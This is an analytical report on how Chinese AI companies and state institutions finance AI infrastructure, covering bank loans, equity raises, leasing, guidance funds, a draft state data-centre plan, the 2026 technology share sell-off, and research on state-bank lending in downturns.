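Tencent paid a median rate of 2.8% on its long-term yuan loans in 2025, Huxiu reports. The five largest American cloud companies pay an effective rate of about 4.4% on their long-term bonds. Chinese banks lend mainly from customer deposits and base their rates on a benchmark that the central bank publishes, so their rates don't rise when bond investors in New York demand higher yields.

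Cheap credit lets a company buy only slightly more chips. A company that borrows 10 billion yuan for chips and repays it in equal instalments over five years pays about 2.17 billion a year at 2.8% interest and 2.27 billion at 4.4%, so the lower rate lets it buy less than 5% more chips for the same yearly payment. Chinese companies' advantage would become large only if American companies had to borrow at rates like the 17.5% on CoreWeave's unsecured bonds.

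Interest rates are low partly because few Chinese companies want to borrow. Rhodium Group's *China's Financial and Fiscal Decay* (2026) explains that banks find fewer and fewer clients willing to pay more than 3%. State-owned companies, which can press banks for lower rates, are taking a growing share of new loans, while private companies' share is shrinking. A private AI start-up may therefore be unable to get a loan at the low average rate, or at all.

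Beijing has been trying to change this. China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* (2025) reports that banks had 3.27 trillion yuan of loans outstanding to small and medium-sized technology companies at the end of 2024, 21% more than a year before. That is three and a half times this year's forecast AI capital expenditure, but the loans went to every kind of technology company, so the total is not a measure of AI funding. Banks still prefer big, established borrowers because decades of badly directed investment have left them with losses they want to put off recognising, according to Rhodium Group's *The Mountain is High the Lead Investor is Far Away* (2024).

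The loans that banks have designed for AI start-ups are very small. Caixin's *Chinese Banks Launch ‘Token Loans’ to Fund AI Firms* (2026) describes how Bank of China, Agricultural Bank of China and others lend against a company's use of computing power or tokens, the units of text that a model processes. This lets a company borrow without owning a building or factory. A typical borrower gets several million yuan. A thousand loans of 5 million yuan each would total about 0.5% of this year's capital expenditure.

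ByteDance reportedly borrowed $29.6 billion in September through a syndicated loan, with about 30 banks each lending a part. If all the money went into AI, it would cover about a fifth of China's forecast AI spending for the year. ByteDance borrowed outside mainland China, so the low domestic interest rates don't necessarily apply to the loan.

### Shares, bonds and leases

Independent developers can't borrow much because they own little that a bank could seize. Much of their value lies in a few hundred researchers. So they raise money by selling shares, first to private investors and then on the stock market. Zhipu AI, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI together raised 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026.

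Chinese AI companies raise money on Hong Kong's stock exchange. Zhipu AI and MiniMax both listed there in January, and six AI and chip companies raised $3.6 billion between them that month (The Wire China, 2026). Platform companies also use the exchange, and in August Alibaba launched a $10 billion share sale to pay for data centres.

Investors were paying high prices for Chinese AI developers with very little revenue. Moonshot's valuation rose from $4 billion at the end of 2025 to $50 billion in August. DeepSeek was valued at 163 times its annual recurring revenue and Moonshot at about 50 times, compared with 34 times for OpenAI and 21 for Anthropic. In Yicai's *Chinese AI Draws More Funding in Six Months Than All of 2025*, a fund manager said that start-ups whose businesses had hardly changed were seeking two or three rounds of funding at once. He thought this might be a healthy bubble.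 Chinese technology shares have fallen heavily since late July, so developers will probably find it harder to raise another 179 billion.

Even in 2025, a good year, Chinese developers had far less outside money than their American competitors. Private investment in AI was $12.4 billion in China and $285.9 billion in the United States, according to *China's AI financing gap* (Stan, 2026). The comparison understates China's AI funding because it leaves out the platforms' own spending.

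Bonds play a small part. Tencent and Baidu pay only about 2.6% on their long-term yuan bonds, so cost isn't the deterrent. Rhodium says companies prefer banks because they ask for less disclosure than bond investors do and readily accept data centres as security. Companies may be starting to use bonds more. World Journal's *中衝刺AI基建 今年資本支出倍增至9320億 仍比不上美國* reports that the three big platforms have begun to rely more on both loans and bonds, and have sold some of their short-term investments to raise cash.

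The central bank has also opened the bond market to private investment firms that back young technology companies, with a state scheme covering some of the risk. The second batch of bonds was worth 930 million yuan (Caixin, *China Backs Second Batch of $131 Million Bond Issuance*, 2025), about 0.1% of this year's forecast AI capital expenditure.

Leasing matters more than either. According to the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, 54.3% of new computing-centre projects in the first half of 2026 involved finance leases. In a common version, a company sells its chips to a leasing firm for cash and rents them back. This works much like CoreWeave's chip-backed loans, and the lender faces the same risk that the chips will be worth little in two or three years. A company in Sichuan that had used such deals to buy chips went bankrupt, and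 15 licensed leasing firms took losses in the second quarter. Chinese AI leasing could therefore run into trouble even without a Western credit shock.

Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent back several of the leading developers, which are among the biggest users of the three companies' computing power. Some of what the companies invest probably comes back to them as cloud revenue. Xiong had also said that China had no "circular financing", in which a company invests in a customer that then spends the money on the investor's products, but that is now doubtful.

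### Guidance funds and the Big Fund

Supporters of the Chinese system say it supplies the patient capital that AI needs and markets alone won't provide. One of them, quoted in China Banking News' *Why China believes it will win the global AI race*, credits the combination of policy banks, industry funds, government guidance funds and the stock market.

A government guidance fund is a state fund that buys stakes in companies in industries the government wants to promote and tries to attract private money alongside its own. In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Leia Wang describes how these funds became important as other investors left. The share of Chinese venture deals, by value, that included foreign investors fell from 54.8% in 2018 to about 20% in 2023. Beijing's crackdown on its own internet companies and tighter rules on wealth-management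 products drove away much of the domestic private money. By 2024, state-owned investors were supplying 82% of new money going into Chinese venture funds.

The headline totals mix several kinds of number, and Wang is careful to separate them.

| Fund | Amount (billion yuan) | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| All guidance funds, to the end of 2024 | 7,700 | Committed, not necessarily paid in |
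| The same, without infrastructure partnerships | 6,440 | Committed, against a target of 10,390 |
| "Big Fund" for chips, first phase (2014) | 138.7 | Invested in chipmakers and their suppliers |
| Big Fund, second phase (2019) | 204 | Size of the fund |
| Big Fund, third phase (2024) | 344 | Size of the fund |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund (January 2025) | 60 | Size of the fund |
| National venture capital guidance fund (2025) | 100 | Size of the fund |
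| Money the venture fund should attract from others | 1,000 | Target over its lifetime |

Wang reports that nearly a quarter of guidance-fund money went to AI-related companies between 2000 and 2023. Companies have received only part of the 7.7 trillion the funds have promised, so a quarter of that total is not a measure of China's AI budget.

The Big Fund, officially the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, is the state fund that matters most for computing power. Most of its original money came from the finance ministry and China Development Bank, the largest policy bank. It bought stakes in SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, in the memory maker YMTC, and in companies that make chipmaking equipment. Its three phases total 687 billion yuan over a decade, less than Chinese companies will spend on AI infrastructure in 2026 alone. That comparison understates the fund's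 effect, because a chip factory it helped build in 2016 may still be producing chips today.

The Chinese state provides a larger share of investment in AI chips than in models and applications. Since 2023, guidance funds and similar government vehicles have provided 47% of equity investment in AI chips and servers, and banks, most of them state-owned, another 14%. In AI cloud computing, direct government investment is about 30%. Private investors provide most of the money for models and applications. *Full Stack* (2025), from the American research organisation RAND, attributes most of the growth of Chinese AI to private technology companies, with additional support from the state.

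Beijing has reasons for these priorities. Factories and servers can serve as collateral for loans and show up in official statistics. They also reduce China's dependence on foreign suppliers, which chatbots do little to change. Zongyuan Zoe Liu, in *China's Economic Grand Strategy*, describes how American sanctions on the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei from 2018 made Chinese leaders fear that foreign governments would cut off their companies' supplies.

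DeepSeek is the exception. A hedge fund that trades Chinese shares funded it for years. It is now partly state-owned, and investors value it partly because they expect the government to back it, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Beijing has shown that it will put money into a frontier developer, though one case does not establish a policy.

### Why patient money becomes impatient

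Guidance funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, but Wang, who interviewed Chinese investors and start-up employees, found that companies often face a demand for returns within three to five years. The period shortens as the money passes through successive investors, each of whom adds conditions. The 2025 venture fund, for example, has three tiers. A national company invests in three regional funds, for the Beijing area, the Yangtze delta and the Greater Bay Area around Hong Kong and Shenzhen. The regional funds invest in smaller funds, usually run by private venture capitalists, which invest in companies.

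Local officials change posts every three to five years, and their promotion depends on the results they can show from recent years. A data centre that opens next year therefore helps an official more than a research programme that may succeed in ten years. Officials also commonly require companies they fund to reinvest some of the money locally, for example by opening an office or factory in the city. A model developer may have to spend money on premises it doesn't need instead of on computing power and researchers.

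Venture capitalists protect themselves with buyback clauses, which require a company to buy back the investor's stake with interest if it fails to list on a stock exchange by a certain date or misses a revenue or valuation target. More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include one, and in about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Suppose a fund pays 100 million yuan for a stake in 2026 with a five-year deadline and 8% compound interest. If the company hasn't listed by 2031, it owes the fund about 147 million yuan just after failing to raise money from the public.

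An investment that looks like equity can turn into a debt if the investor has a buyback right. Guidance from the Supreme People's Court makes this more likely, because it gives investors only six months to use the right once they have it. Investors who might have waited must demand repayment or lose the right, and each has a reason to demand it before the others do. When the stock market is closed to new companies, many of these debts can fall due together. State-backed investors at the top of the funding chain do not prevent this, which may be the biggest weakness in the argument that Chinese AI has patient funding.

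The system also encourages investors to crowd into whatever Beijing has just named a priority. By mid-2023 China had at least 130 large language models, many of them nearly identical, and all of them needed chips. Wang concludes that the state gets a poor financial return but still builds industries quickly, because fierce competition drives prices down and spreads the technology. That seems right for electric cars and cheap AI services, but much less clearly so for frontier models, where one company with 100,000 good chips can do things that a hundred companies with 1,000 each cannot.

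### Telecoms companies, government debt and the 2 trillion yuan plan

China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom are state-owned companies with steady income from phone and internet customers. They can put that income into data centres, and borrow from banks that regard them as nearly as safe as the government. The state can also tell them to keep building when a private company would stop.

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Chinese government was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. According to *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026), government borrowing would provide some of the money, and the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, is leading the work. China Mobile and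 China Telecom would run most of the network, which would link scattered computing sites into one system by 2028. At least 80% of the core technology would have to be Chinese.

Government debt is the source of funding that a Western credit shock would affect least. Investors who buy Chinese government bonds rely on the state to repay them, whether or not a particular data centre in Inner Mongolia makes a profit, and taxpayers bear any loss.

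Spread evenly over five years, the plan's 2 trillion yuan is 400 billion a year, or about 43% of what Chinese companies will spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. That is $59 billion a year, about 7% of this year's American data-centre investment. Some of the money may not be new, because the telecoms companies already have building plans, which Rhodium's total includes. The plan was also still a draft. In August the planning agency discussed combining computing capacity with new power systems and communications networks, which fits the reported plan but doesn't commit any money to it.

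### Whether money or chips is the tighter limit

Tian and Wright think that chip supply and financing both limit Chinese AI spending, and the recent past suggests that chip supply was the tighter limit. Tencent's capital expenditure drifted down in 2025 even though the company was very profitable, because it couldn't get enough AI chips. In 2026 SMIC produced more chips, and Nvidia's H200 chips became easier to buy. Growth in Chinese AI spending then jumped from 33% to 103%, as companies found the money almost as soon as they could buy the chips.

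Wright told The New York Times that financing constraints "will be probably more decisive" in the long run, Stan reports. He points to the revenue of China's AI models, which together bring in about $10.7 billion a year. That is less than 8% of this year's capital expenditure and about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue. A company can cover the gap with advertising profits for a few years, but Chinese consumers aren't spending enough for those profits to grow quickly.

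Wang disagrees, at least about start-ups. She argues that American rules against investing in Chinese technology won't change much because these companies are held back by a lack of customers rather than money, and they increasingly look for customers abroad. The two positions are closer than they seem, because a shortage of paying customers eventually makes it harder for developers to raise money.

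Independent developers are already limited mainly by money. DeepSeek's founder has said, "We simply can’t afford to train the largest models." The platforms are likely to remain limited more by chips than by money through 2027. In November Washington moved to stop Chinese companies renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, and Tencent said its next model would take longer to train as a result. Tencent didn't complain of a shortage of money, which is unsurprising given how little debt it has. Finance could become the tighter limit for the platforms around 2028 if their AI businesses are still losing money and Chinese factories are making enough chips.

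The government could pay for much more. Even in 2027, AI will account for only 1.5% to 2% of all investment in China. But Tian and Wright expect that if the state spends more aggressively, the money will go to chips rather than frontier developers. DeepSeek and Moonshot would then benefit only once new factories were producing chips, and they would still need money to buy or rent those chips.

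## How far Western market falls reach Chinese AI companies

The main reason to think Chinese AI could withstand a Western credit shock is that platform profits, yuan bank loans and state funds all come from inside China. But *China's $1.7 trillion AI rout* (Yu and Hsu, Bloomberg) reports that companies in three indexes of Chinese technology shares lost a combined $1.7 trillion of market value between the end of June and 20 November 2026. That is about twelve times what Chinese companies will spend on AI infrastructure this year. A fall in share prices doesn't take cash from a company, but AI development slows if the fall makes it harder to raise money or if its causes also cut the company's income.

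### Share prices

Much of the fall came before the Western sell-off. The STAR 50, an index of chip and AI companies listed in Shanghai, rose about 75% between April and June, to more than 80 times its companies' expected annual earnings. By 17 October it had lost nearly 40%, according to *China's Equity Market Plunges 40% As Chipmakers Lose Half Their Value* (2026). By 20 November it had lost 44.2%, according to the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo's *中 기술주 지수 시총, 2300조 증발*. It therefore fell only about 7% more in the five weeks when the Western sell-off was deepening.

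Over the same five weeks, ChiNext, a Shenzhen index made up largely of technology hardware companies, fell about another 20%, taking its loss from 36% to 49.1%. Some of its biggest companies sell parts for American data centres. The difference between the two indexes is consistent with the Western sell-off reaching China mainly through fears about American orders, though two indexes over five weeks are thin evidence. The Hang Seng Tech index, which includes Alibaba and Tencent, lost 21.5% between the end of June and 20 November, less than half as much as either mainland index.

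Several causes of the fall in Chinese AI companies' valuations were domestic. Business AM's *DeepSeek raises €13bn to strengthen position in AI market* reports that DeepSeek's cheap V4.1 Flash model, released in September, pulled down the valuations of its rivals Zhipu AI and MiniMax. Lianhe Zaobao's *英媒：中国监管机构要求投行暂停推进企业IPO* summarises a *Financial Times* report that tax inspectors were looking into offshore trusts and that some billionaires sold shares to pay their tax bills. Chinese consumers were spending little. Washington's draft rules against renting Nvidia chips abroad also made Chinese models look less likely to keep up. Yu and Hsu note that in November, four months after Moonshot's K3 had rivalled the best American models, none of the ten most advanced models on one widely used index was Chinese.

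Foreign investors withdrew an estimated 90 billion yuan from mainland shares through the Hong Kong trading link in the third quarter, more than half of what had come in between April and June. Reuters' *China cabinet calls for greater role by 'national team' investors* (2026) reports that even the state news agency Xinhua accepts that the market is vulnerable to swings in American bond yields and to cross-border flows. City News Service's *Global Tech Selloff Snares Chinese Stocks Amid Doubts About the AI Boom* reports that in the week to 20 November, the worst for Wall Street's technology shares in six years, ChiNext fell 8.8%, South Korea's Kospi index 7.9% and Japan's Nikkei 7.7%. The broader Shanghai market fell 2.8%. Chinese technology shares appear about as sensitive to global market sentiment as Korean or Japanese shares, which makes it hard to support a strong claim that they are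 insulated.

### New share sales

Low share prices hurt a company when it needs to sell more shares. Ten companies each raised more than $1 billion by listing in Hong Kong this year, and eight of them were trading below their offer price in late November, according to the Indian business newspaper Mint. The largest was Zhongji Innolight, which makes optical modules that carry data between machines in data centres. It raised $7.8 billion, and its shares have since fallen about 39%.

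The buyers of those shares bear the loss. Investors who bought into Alibaba's $10.2 billion share sale in August have lost more than a fifth of their money, but Alibaba still has the $10.2 billion. Companies raised $98.1 billion from share sales of all kinds in Hong Kong this year, the most since 2021, in a boom that ran through the summer. Chinese AI companies were lucky to raise money before the autumn, and some of the damage from the autumn will appear only when that money runs out.

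Zhipu AI, also known as Z.AI, shows how quickly the terms for raising money can change. Its shares rose 2,000% in less than six months and then fell more than 85% from their June peak, according to The Straits Times' *China’s next AI deals clouded by sell-off after Anthropic IPO* (2026). On those figures, they still trade at up to three times their starting price, so the fall mostly reversed a bubble. But Zhipu would now have to issue nearly seven times as many shares as in June to raise the same amount. MiniMax fell below its issue price in November.

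The Chinese state then made listing harder. On 3 November the *Financial Times* reported that the securities regulator had informally told investment banks to pause new listings until the market recovered. Reuters could not verify this at first (*China regulator tells banks to pause IPOs*). A day later, four people told Reuters that the regulator had given guidance to slow listings by AI and chip companies (*Chipmaker YMTC's IPO on hold as China tightens share sale approvals*). Their account confirms a slowdown, but it is still unclear whether the pause covers every company.

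YMTC, the memory maker the Big Fund helped finance, has put its Shanghai listing on hold. It had planned to raise 33 billion yuan ($4.9 billion), and the delay could slow its factory expansion. People with knowledge of the matter expect the listing in the first half of 2027 if the market allows it.

Three model developers are also waiting:

- DeepSeek hopes to list in early 2027.
- Moonshot AI is preparing to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter and wants to raise as much as $5 billion.
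- StepFun, a start-up in Shanghai, is considering raising about $500 million.

Hong Kong has its own securities regulator, so a mainland pause need not stop a listing there. But the Hong Kong regulator has also asked banks to improve the quality of the deals they bring. Alibaba's chip-design unit, T-Head, filed confidentially for a Hong Kong listing in November, so the queue of applicants is not shrinking much. Maxence Visseau of Arkevium Capital expects investors to demand bigger discounts next year, and some companies to wait rather than accept them.

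Listing delays can also trigger the buyback clauses in Chinese venture deals, so a regulator that postpones listings to protect current shareholders may leave some start-ups in debt to their early investors.

### Debt sold abroad

A Western credit shock affects Chinese companies' costs most directly through dollar borrowing, because interest rates on dollar debt follow American government rates whatever the borrower's nationality. Ten-year American government bonds yielded nearly 5% in late October, according to *China's Stock Market Has Lost $2.4 Trillion* (2026).

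Tencent sold $5.7 billion of debt in October, while mainland shares had their worst month in more than a decade. The sale raised a little under half of Tencent's third-quarter capital expenditure. If the interest rate had been a percentage point higher, Tencent would have paid an extra $57 million a year, less than 0.2% of its annual profit. ByteDance had already borrowed $29.6 billion offshore in September. Lenders treated the strongest Chinese borrowers much as they treated Alphabet, but neither deal shows what they would charge a weak one.

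Chinese start-ups probably could not have sold such bonds even before October, since they have little profit and few assets. So a rise in foreign interest rates mostly affects companies that can afford to pay more. A sharp fall in the yuan would be worse, because it would raise the cost of repaying dollar debts out of yuan income. The yuan did not fall sharply in the autumn, and on 27 November it was close to its strongest level in four years, according to CNA's *China stocks surge most in two years*.

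### Private rounds priced against American rivals

Investors value a private start-up by looking for a similar listed company, and they can now use Anthropic. Its shares rose 17% on the first day of trading and fell 8.5% on the second, leaving them about 7% above the offer price. Kieron Poon of Aberdeen Investments thinks a listed market leader will help other developers sell shares by setting a benchmark and helping investors understand how these businesses work.

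Comparison with Western valuations could also hurt Chinese AI companies, because investors have been paying more for each dollar of their revenue. At Anthropic's multiple of 21 times annual recurring revenue, Moonshot would be worth about $21 billion instead of $50 billion. To raise $5 billion, it would have to sell roughly a quarter of the company instead of a tenth. DeepSeek's valuation would fall by 87% at the same multiple.

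DeepSeek nevertheless raised about 100 billion yuan this autumn, twice its original target. Tencent and the battery maker CATL were among the largest investors, and company registration records also list China Mobile, China Telecom and several private investment firms, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). Tencent has a business interest in DeepSeek's models and the telecoms companies answer to the state, so they were not valuing DeepSeek only by comparison with an American rival. Investors like these may accept a price that a fund manager in New York would refuse.

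But one successful round is weak evidence about the others, because DeepSeek is the best-known Chinese developer and its talks began before the worst of the sell-off. A clearer test will come when Moonshot or StepFun seeks money from outside investors who can compare the price with Anthropic's every day.

### Exports and local budgets

Some Chinese companies depend on the American AI boom for their sales. Innolight's optical modules go into American data centres, and if American companies cancel projects, Innolight loses orders even if it can borrow easily at home. Bush Chu, who manages Chinese shares at Aberdeen, told Yu and Hsu that investors were worried about a slowdown in AI spending and about whether supply-chain trade between the two countries could last. American restrictions on Chinese data-centre parts also threaten these sales.

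Lost exports would do little direct harm to Chinese model developers and might help them slightly, since suppliers with idle factories would have reason to offer data centres in China better prices. The indirect harm could be larger. In February, Rhodium Group described the Chinese economy as far more dependent on exports in 2026 than in earlier years, because demand at home was so weak. A Western recession would therefore cut factory profits, wages and tax receipts, which would reduce the consumer spending that pays for Tencent's and Alibaba's data centres.

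This would also hurt local governments, which the property slump has already left short of money. They earn much of their income by selling land to developers, and those sales brought in 4.15 trillion yuan in 2025, less than half the 8.7 trillion of 2021. Developers pay with a one-year lag, so weak sales in late 2025 reduce budgets in 2026. Total income from taxes, fees and land fell by almost 1.1 trillion yuan last year, which Rhodium says was more than all estimated hardware investment in AI and robotics. Cities with shrinking budgets will struggle to pay the money they have promised to government guidance funds. The slump caused most of this strain, and a fall in exports would add to it over several budget years.

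### What the state did and what companies did

State action and ordinary company finance both held up in the autumn, but they had very different effects on the money available for AI.

| Event | Who acted | Effect on money for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent's debt sale, $5.7 billion | Tencent and its lenders | New money |
| Tencent's and Alibaba's capital expenditure | The companies | Direct spending on AI and other assets |
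| DeepSeek's funding round, about 100 billion yuan | Private companies and funds, with state-owned companies | New money |
| Net purchases of share funds, nearly 800 billion yuan | State-backed funds and other investors | None directly |
| Buybacks and share purchases by large shareholders, nearly 60 billion yuan | Listed companies and their owners, with official encouragement | Buybacks use up company cash |
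| Slower approval of listings | Securities regulator | Delays new money |
| Pledge of market support on 27 November | Cabinet | May help later share sales |

The share fund purchases since early October that Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) reports are by far the largest sum, equal to about 86% of what Chinese companies will spend on AI infrastructure this year. Central Huijin, a state investment company, leads the group of state-backed buyers that traders call the "national team", though the total also includes other buyers. The funds use this money to buy existing shares from other investors, so the companies get no cash unless they later sell new shares at a better price.

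The cabinet went further on 27 November, calling for a larger role for state-backed funds and asking Central Huijin to act as something close to a stabilisation fund. The STAR 50 rose 15% that day and the CSI 300, the main index of large mainland companies, rose 4.2%, according to Mint's *China Spurs Biggest Stock Gain Since 2024 on Rare Midday Vow*. A 15% rise recovers only about a fifth of a 44% fall. Economists at Nomura said the market's long-term direction still depends on the economy, company earnings and conditions abroad.

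Earlier support had not stopped the decline. State-backed funds had been buying shares since July, and on 2 November the central bank cut the interest rate on its funding for share buybacks from 1.25% to 1%. Investors mostly saw the state's purchases as slowing the losses, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Cabinet stresses market support in rare statement* (2026). The state has shown that it will spend heavily to protect shareholders, but not yet that it would replace money AI developers lose.

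Company spending is weaker evidence of insulation than it looks. Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter was 527% higher than a year earlier, Eastmoney's *资本开支814亿、同比增527%* (2026) reports, and Alibaba's was 60% higher. Both figures cover July to September, before the Western sell-off began, so they can't show how either company responded to it. Tencent's forecast on 18 November that spending would stay near its peak through 2027 is more useful, because managers made it after several weeks of falling markets. American hyperscalers haven't made deep cuts either, and construction of data centres ordered a year ago will continue for some time in both countries.

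### Which developers are most exposed

Developers owned by platform companies have the most protection. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance pay for their models largely from other businesses, and ByteDance is unlisted, so it has no share price to fall. Alibaba is the most exposed of the three. According to Alibaba (2026), its operations brought in 15.7 billion yuan in the third quarter, less than a third of its capital expenditure of 50.5 billion. Its reserves cover the difference for now, but another share sale like August's would bring in considerably less after a market fall.

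DeepSeek is partly state-owned and has just raised more than Tencent spent on capital expenditure in the third quarter, so it can probably postpone its listing. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* lists some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions among its investors, and letting it fail would embarrass them. Few other model developers can expect their investors to be as patient.

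Moonshot and StepFun depend more on market conditions. Moonshot closed what should be its last private round at a valuation of about $50 billion, so it has money for now. If its listing slips by a year, it will have to cut spending or raise more from private investors who know it has fewer options. StepFun is trying to raise much less, but it has neither DeepSeek's fame nor a recent round as large as Moonshot's.

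Zhipu and MiniMax look the most exposed because their shares are publicly traded, so any new shares they sell will be priced close to a market price that has collapsed. DeepSeek's cheap models are also limiting what they can charge customers. Going public did remove the risk that early investors would demand repayment over a failure to list. Both companies also sold shares several times while investors were keen, so their cash may last until the market improves.

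### What the banks and the treasury have left

If private funding stopped, state banks and the government would have to replace it. Rhodium was pessimistic about both in its February report. Banks profit from the difference between the interest they charge and the interest they pay, and that margin fell from about 2.7 percentage points in 2014 to 1.42 at the end of 2025. Their annual profits have stayed at about 2.38 trillion yuan since 2023, even though the government put 520 billion yuan of new capital into the largest banks last year. Annual new lending has dropped from a peak of more than 24 trillion yuan in early 2023 to 15.6 trillion.

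Old bad loans are a heavier burden. Logan Wright, who wrote the report, estimates that banks would have to write off about 10% of their assets, or 30% of a year's GDP, to lend efficiently again. That is nearly 20 years of their current profits, so only the government could pay for it. Meanwhile, banks keep lending to weak local governments and state-owned companies just to stop them collapsing.

The government's finances are weakening too. Taxes and other regular revenue came to 15.4% of GDP in 2025, and the combined deficit of central and local government was 9.0%. Wright expects the deficit to reach 9.5% to 10% this year if revenue keeps falling. He thinks China can keep financing deficits of this size, but mostly by selling bonds to the same banks that make its loans. Extra government borrowing and bank lending therefore draw on much the same pool of money.

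Wright sees no sign that Beijing could use its financial system to repeat a stimulus on the scale of 2009. The International Monetary Fund urged a "more forceful policy response" in the same month, so it evidently thinks Beijing has room to do more than it has tried. Part of their disagreement is about whether Beijing is willing to act, and Chinese officials told the Fund that they had no plans for aggressive measures to raise consumption.

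Beijing could fund AI even within Wright's limits, though it would have to take the money from something else, such as the local governments that banks are keeping afloat. The draft plan for a national network of data centres would cost about 400 billion yuan a year, or 0.3% of GDP and less than 3% of new bank lending. If Tencent and Alibaba kept spending more cash than they brought in at their third-quarter rate for a year, the state could cover their combined shortfall for about the same amount.

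The platforms' AI budgets depend on consumer spending, which would be much harder to replace because reviving it would take a stimulus many times larger than any AI budget. In a long Western recession, Beijing could probably keep data centres under construction, but it would have much more trouble keeping the companies that use them profitable.

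## State-backed investment in earlier downturns

If Western lenders abandoned AI companies while Beijing kept paying for data centres, China would be repeating what it has done in other industries. State money helped Chinese makers of telecoms equipment, solar panels and display screens take market share from foreign rivals, often when those rivals were in trouble. Chinese banks also doubled their lending after the 2008 financial crisis, but much of that credit went to unproductive companies, and some state-backed ventures never made anything.

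### State-owned banks in recessions

Private banks lend more when the economy grows and cut back when it shrinks. State-owned banks might cut back less, because the government that owns them wants a stable economy or because nervous depositors move their savings to them. State-owned banks' managers may also be slow to react, since they gain little from extra profit.

Micco and Panizza (2006), in *Bank ownership and lending behavior*, compared lending by state-owned and private banks in 119 countries between 1995 and 2002. Each extra percentage point of GDP growth was associated with 1.8 points more lending growth at private domestic banks, but only 0.5 points more at majority state-owned banks. When they compared banks within the same country and year, to rule out national events such as interest-rate cuts as an explanation, the gap narrowed from 1.3 points to about 0.5.

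They describe state banks as 50% less procyclical, meaning their lending follows the economy about half as closely. The narrower gap is closer to 30% of the 1.8 points in the first test. If GDP growth fell by five points, lending growth would fall by about 2.7 points less at a state bank than at a private one. That would soften a credit crunch but not prevent it.

The effect was close to zero in industrial countries. Micco and Panizza also tested whether state banks' lending followed the economy less closely only because their managers were lazy, in which case the same should have been true of the banks' other business. It wasn't, which suggests that the banks were smoothing credit on purpose, though Micco and Panizza don't rule out laziness or political motives. They also couldn't tell whether state banks' loans added to total lending or displaced private loans.

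Later studies mostly support the main result but differ on where it holds. *State-Owned Commercial Banks* (Panizza, 2021) lists nine follow-up studies with similar findings. One of them, *Bank ownership and credit over the business cycle* (Bertay, Demirguc-Kunt and Huizinga, 2015), found that state banks in high-income countries lent more in downturns, which contradicts the 2006 result for industrial countries. It also found that state banks smoothed lending more in well-governed countries. For China, *The effects of bank ownership on lending behaviour* reports that company loans ran against the business cycle, particularly at state-owned banks.

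*Bank ownership around the world* (Panizza 2024) offers the most useful test for a Western credit shock because it separates trouble at home from trouble abroad. It covers more than 6,500 banks in 181 countries from 1995 to 2020. When the dollar was strong, which usually means that credit is tight worldwide, state banks in emerging economies supported lending more than private banks did. This supports the idea that China is insulated. But state banks did not stand out when the world economy was growing slowly, and during banking crises at home, their loan growth in emerging economies was 7.6 percentage points lower than that of private domestic banks. China's state banks already carry large hidden losses, so a Western recession that pushed them into crisis could remove the advantage.

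The industries that benefit from steadier lending don't look much like AI either. Panizza (2021) found that labour-intensive industries did relatively better in recessions where state banks were large, whereas a data centre needs a great deal of capital and very few workers.

### Who received the credit in 2009

At the end of 2008 China announced 4 trillion yuan of government spending over two years, equal to 12.6% of its annual GDP, compared with 5.3% for the American stimulus. Beijing also lowered benchmark lending rates and bank reserve requirements, and new bank loans doubled. Chen, Higgins and colleagues estimate in *Impacts of Monetary Stimulus on Credit Allocation and the Macroeconomy* that the monetary part alone had added as much as four percentage points to economic growth by the end of 2009. The programme kept investment going while the rest of the world cut back.

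It was much worse at choosing borrowers. Cong, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Credit Allocation Under Economic Stimulus*, matched confidential loan records from China's 19 largest banks with data on manufacturing companies. Some banks expanded their lending much more than others, and companies rarely changed banks, so they could compare similar companies whose banks happened to have more or less to lend. They left out each bank's loans to a company's own city and industry to avoid mistaking a local boom for extra credit.

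For the same increase in the supply of credit, fully state-owned companies raised their borrowing by 15.7% and private ones by 11.3%. Extra credit had gone mainly to companies that produced more with their capital before the stimulus, but in 2009 and 2010 it went mainly to those that produced less. About 70% of the resulting misallocation came from credit shifting towards state-owned companies, and the rest from credit shifting towards less productive private ones. The shift towards state-owned companies had not reversed by 2013, when the data end.

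Cong and colleagues think that lenders favoured state companies because they expected the government to rescue companies with state connections, which made them the safest borrowers in a recession. Loans to state companies had gone bad more often before the stimulus, and the difference disappeared during it, which is consistent with this explanation. State ownership of the banks does not appear to explain the preference, because banks with more state ownership did not expand their lending faster than others. A recession would give Chinese lenders the same reason to prefer China Mobile to a young model developer.

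The study covers only manufacturing, which received 23% of new bank loans in 2008, according to *Impacts of Monetary Stimulus on Credit Allocation and the Macroeconomy*. But Chen, Gao and colleagues (2020) looked at loans in every sector in *Monetary Stimulus Amidst the Infrastructure Investment Spree* and similarly found that infrastructure investment weakened the effect of easier money on credit to private companies and strengthened it for state companies.

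Local governments paid for much of the building by setting up companies to borrow on their behalf, and local government debt rose from 5.8% of GDP in 2006 to 22% in 2013. This borrowing reduced credit to private companies, according to *Local Crowding‐Out in China* (Huang, Pagano and Panizza, 2020). Chinese banks did most of their lending locally and faced limits on how much they could lend, so lending to local governments often left less for local businesses.

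In an earlier version of the paper, Huang and colleagues report that when a city's debt rose by 14 percentage points of its GDP, its manufacturers' yearly investment fell by about 1.2% of their assets, from an average of 8%. State-owned companies' investment barely changed. Private companies close to banks in a neighbouring city cut investment less than others in the same city, which points to a shortage of credit and is hard to explain if cities only borrowed more because private investment was already weak.

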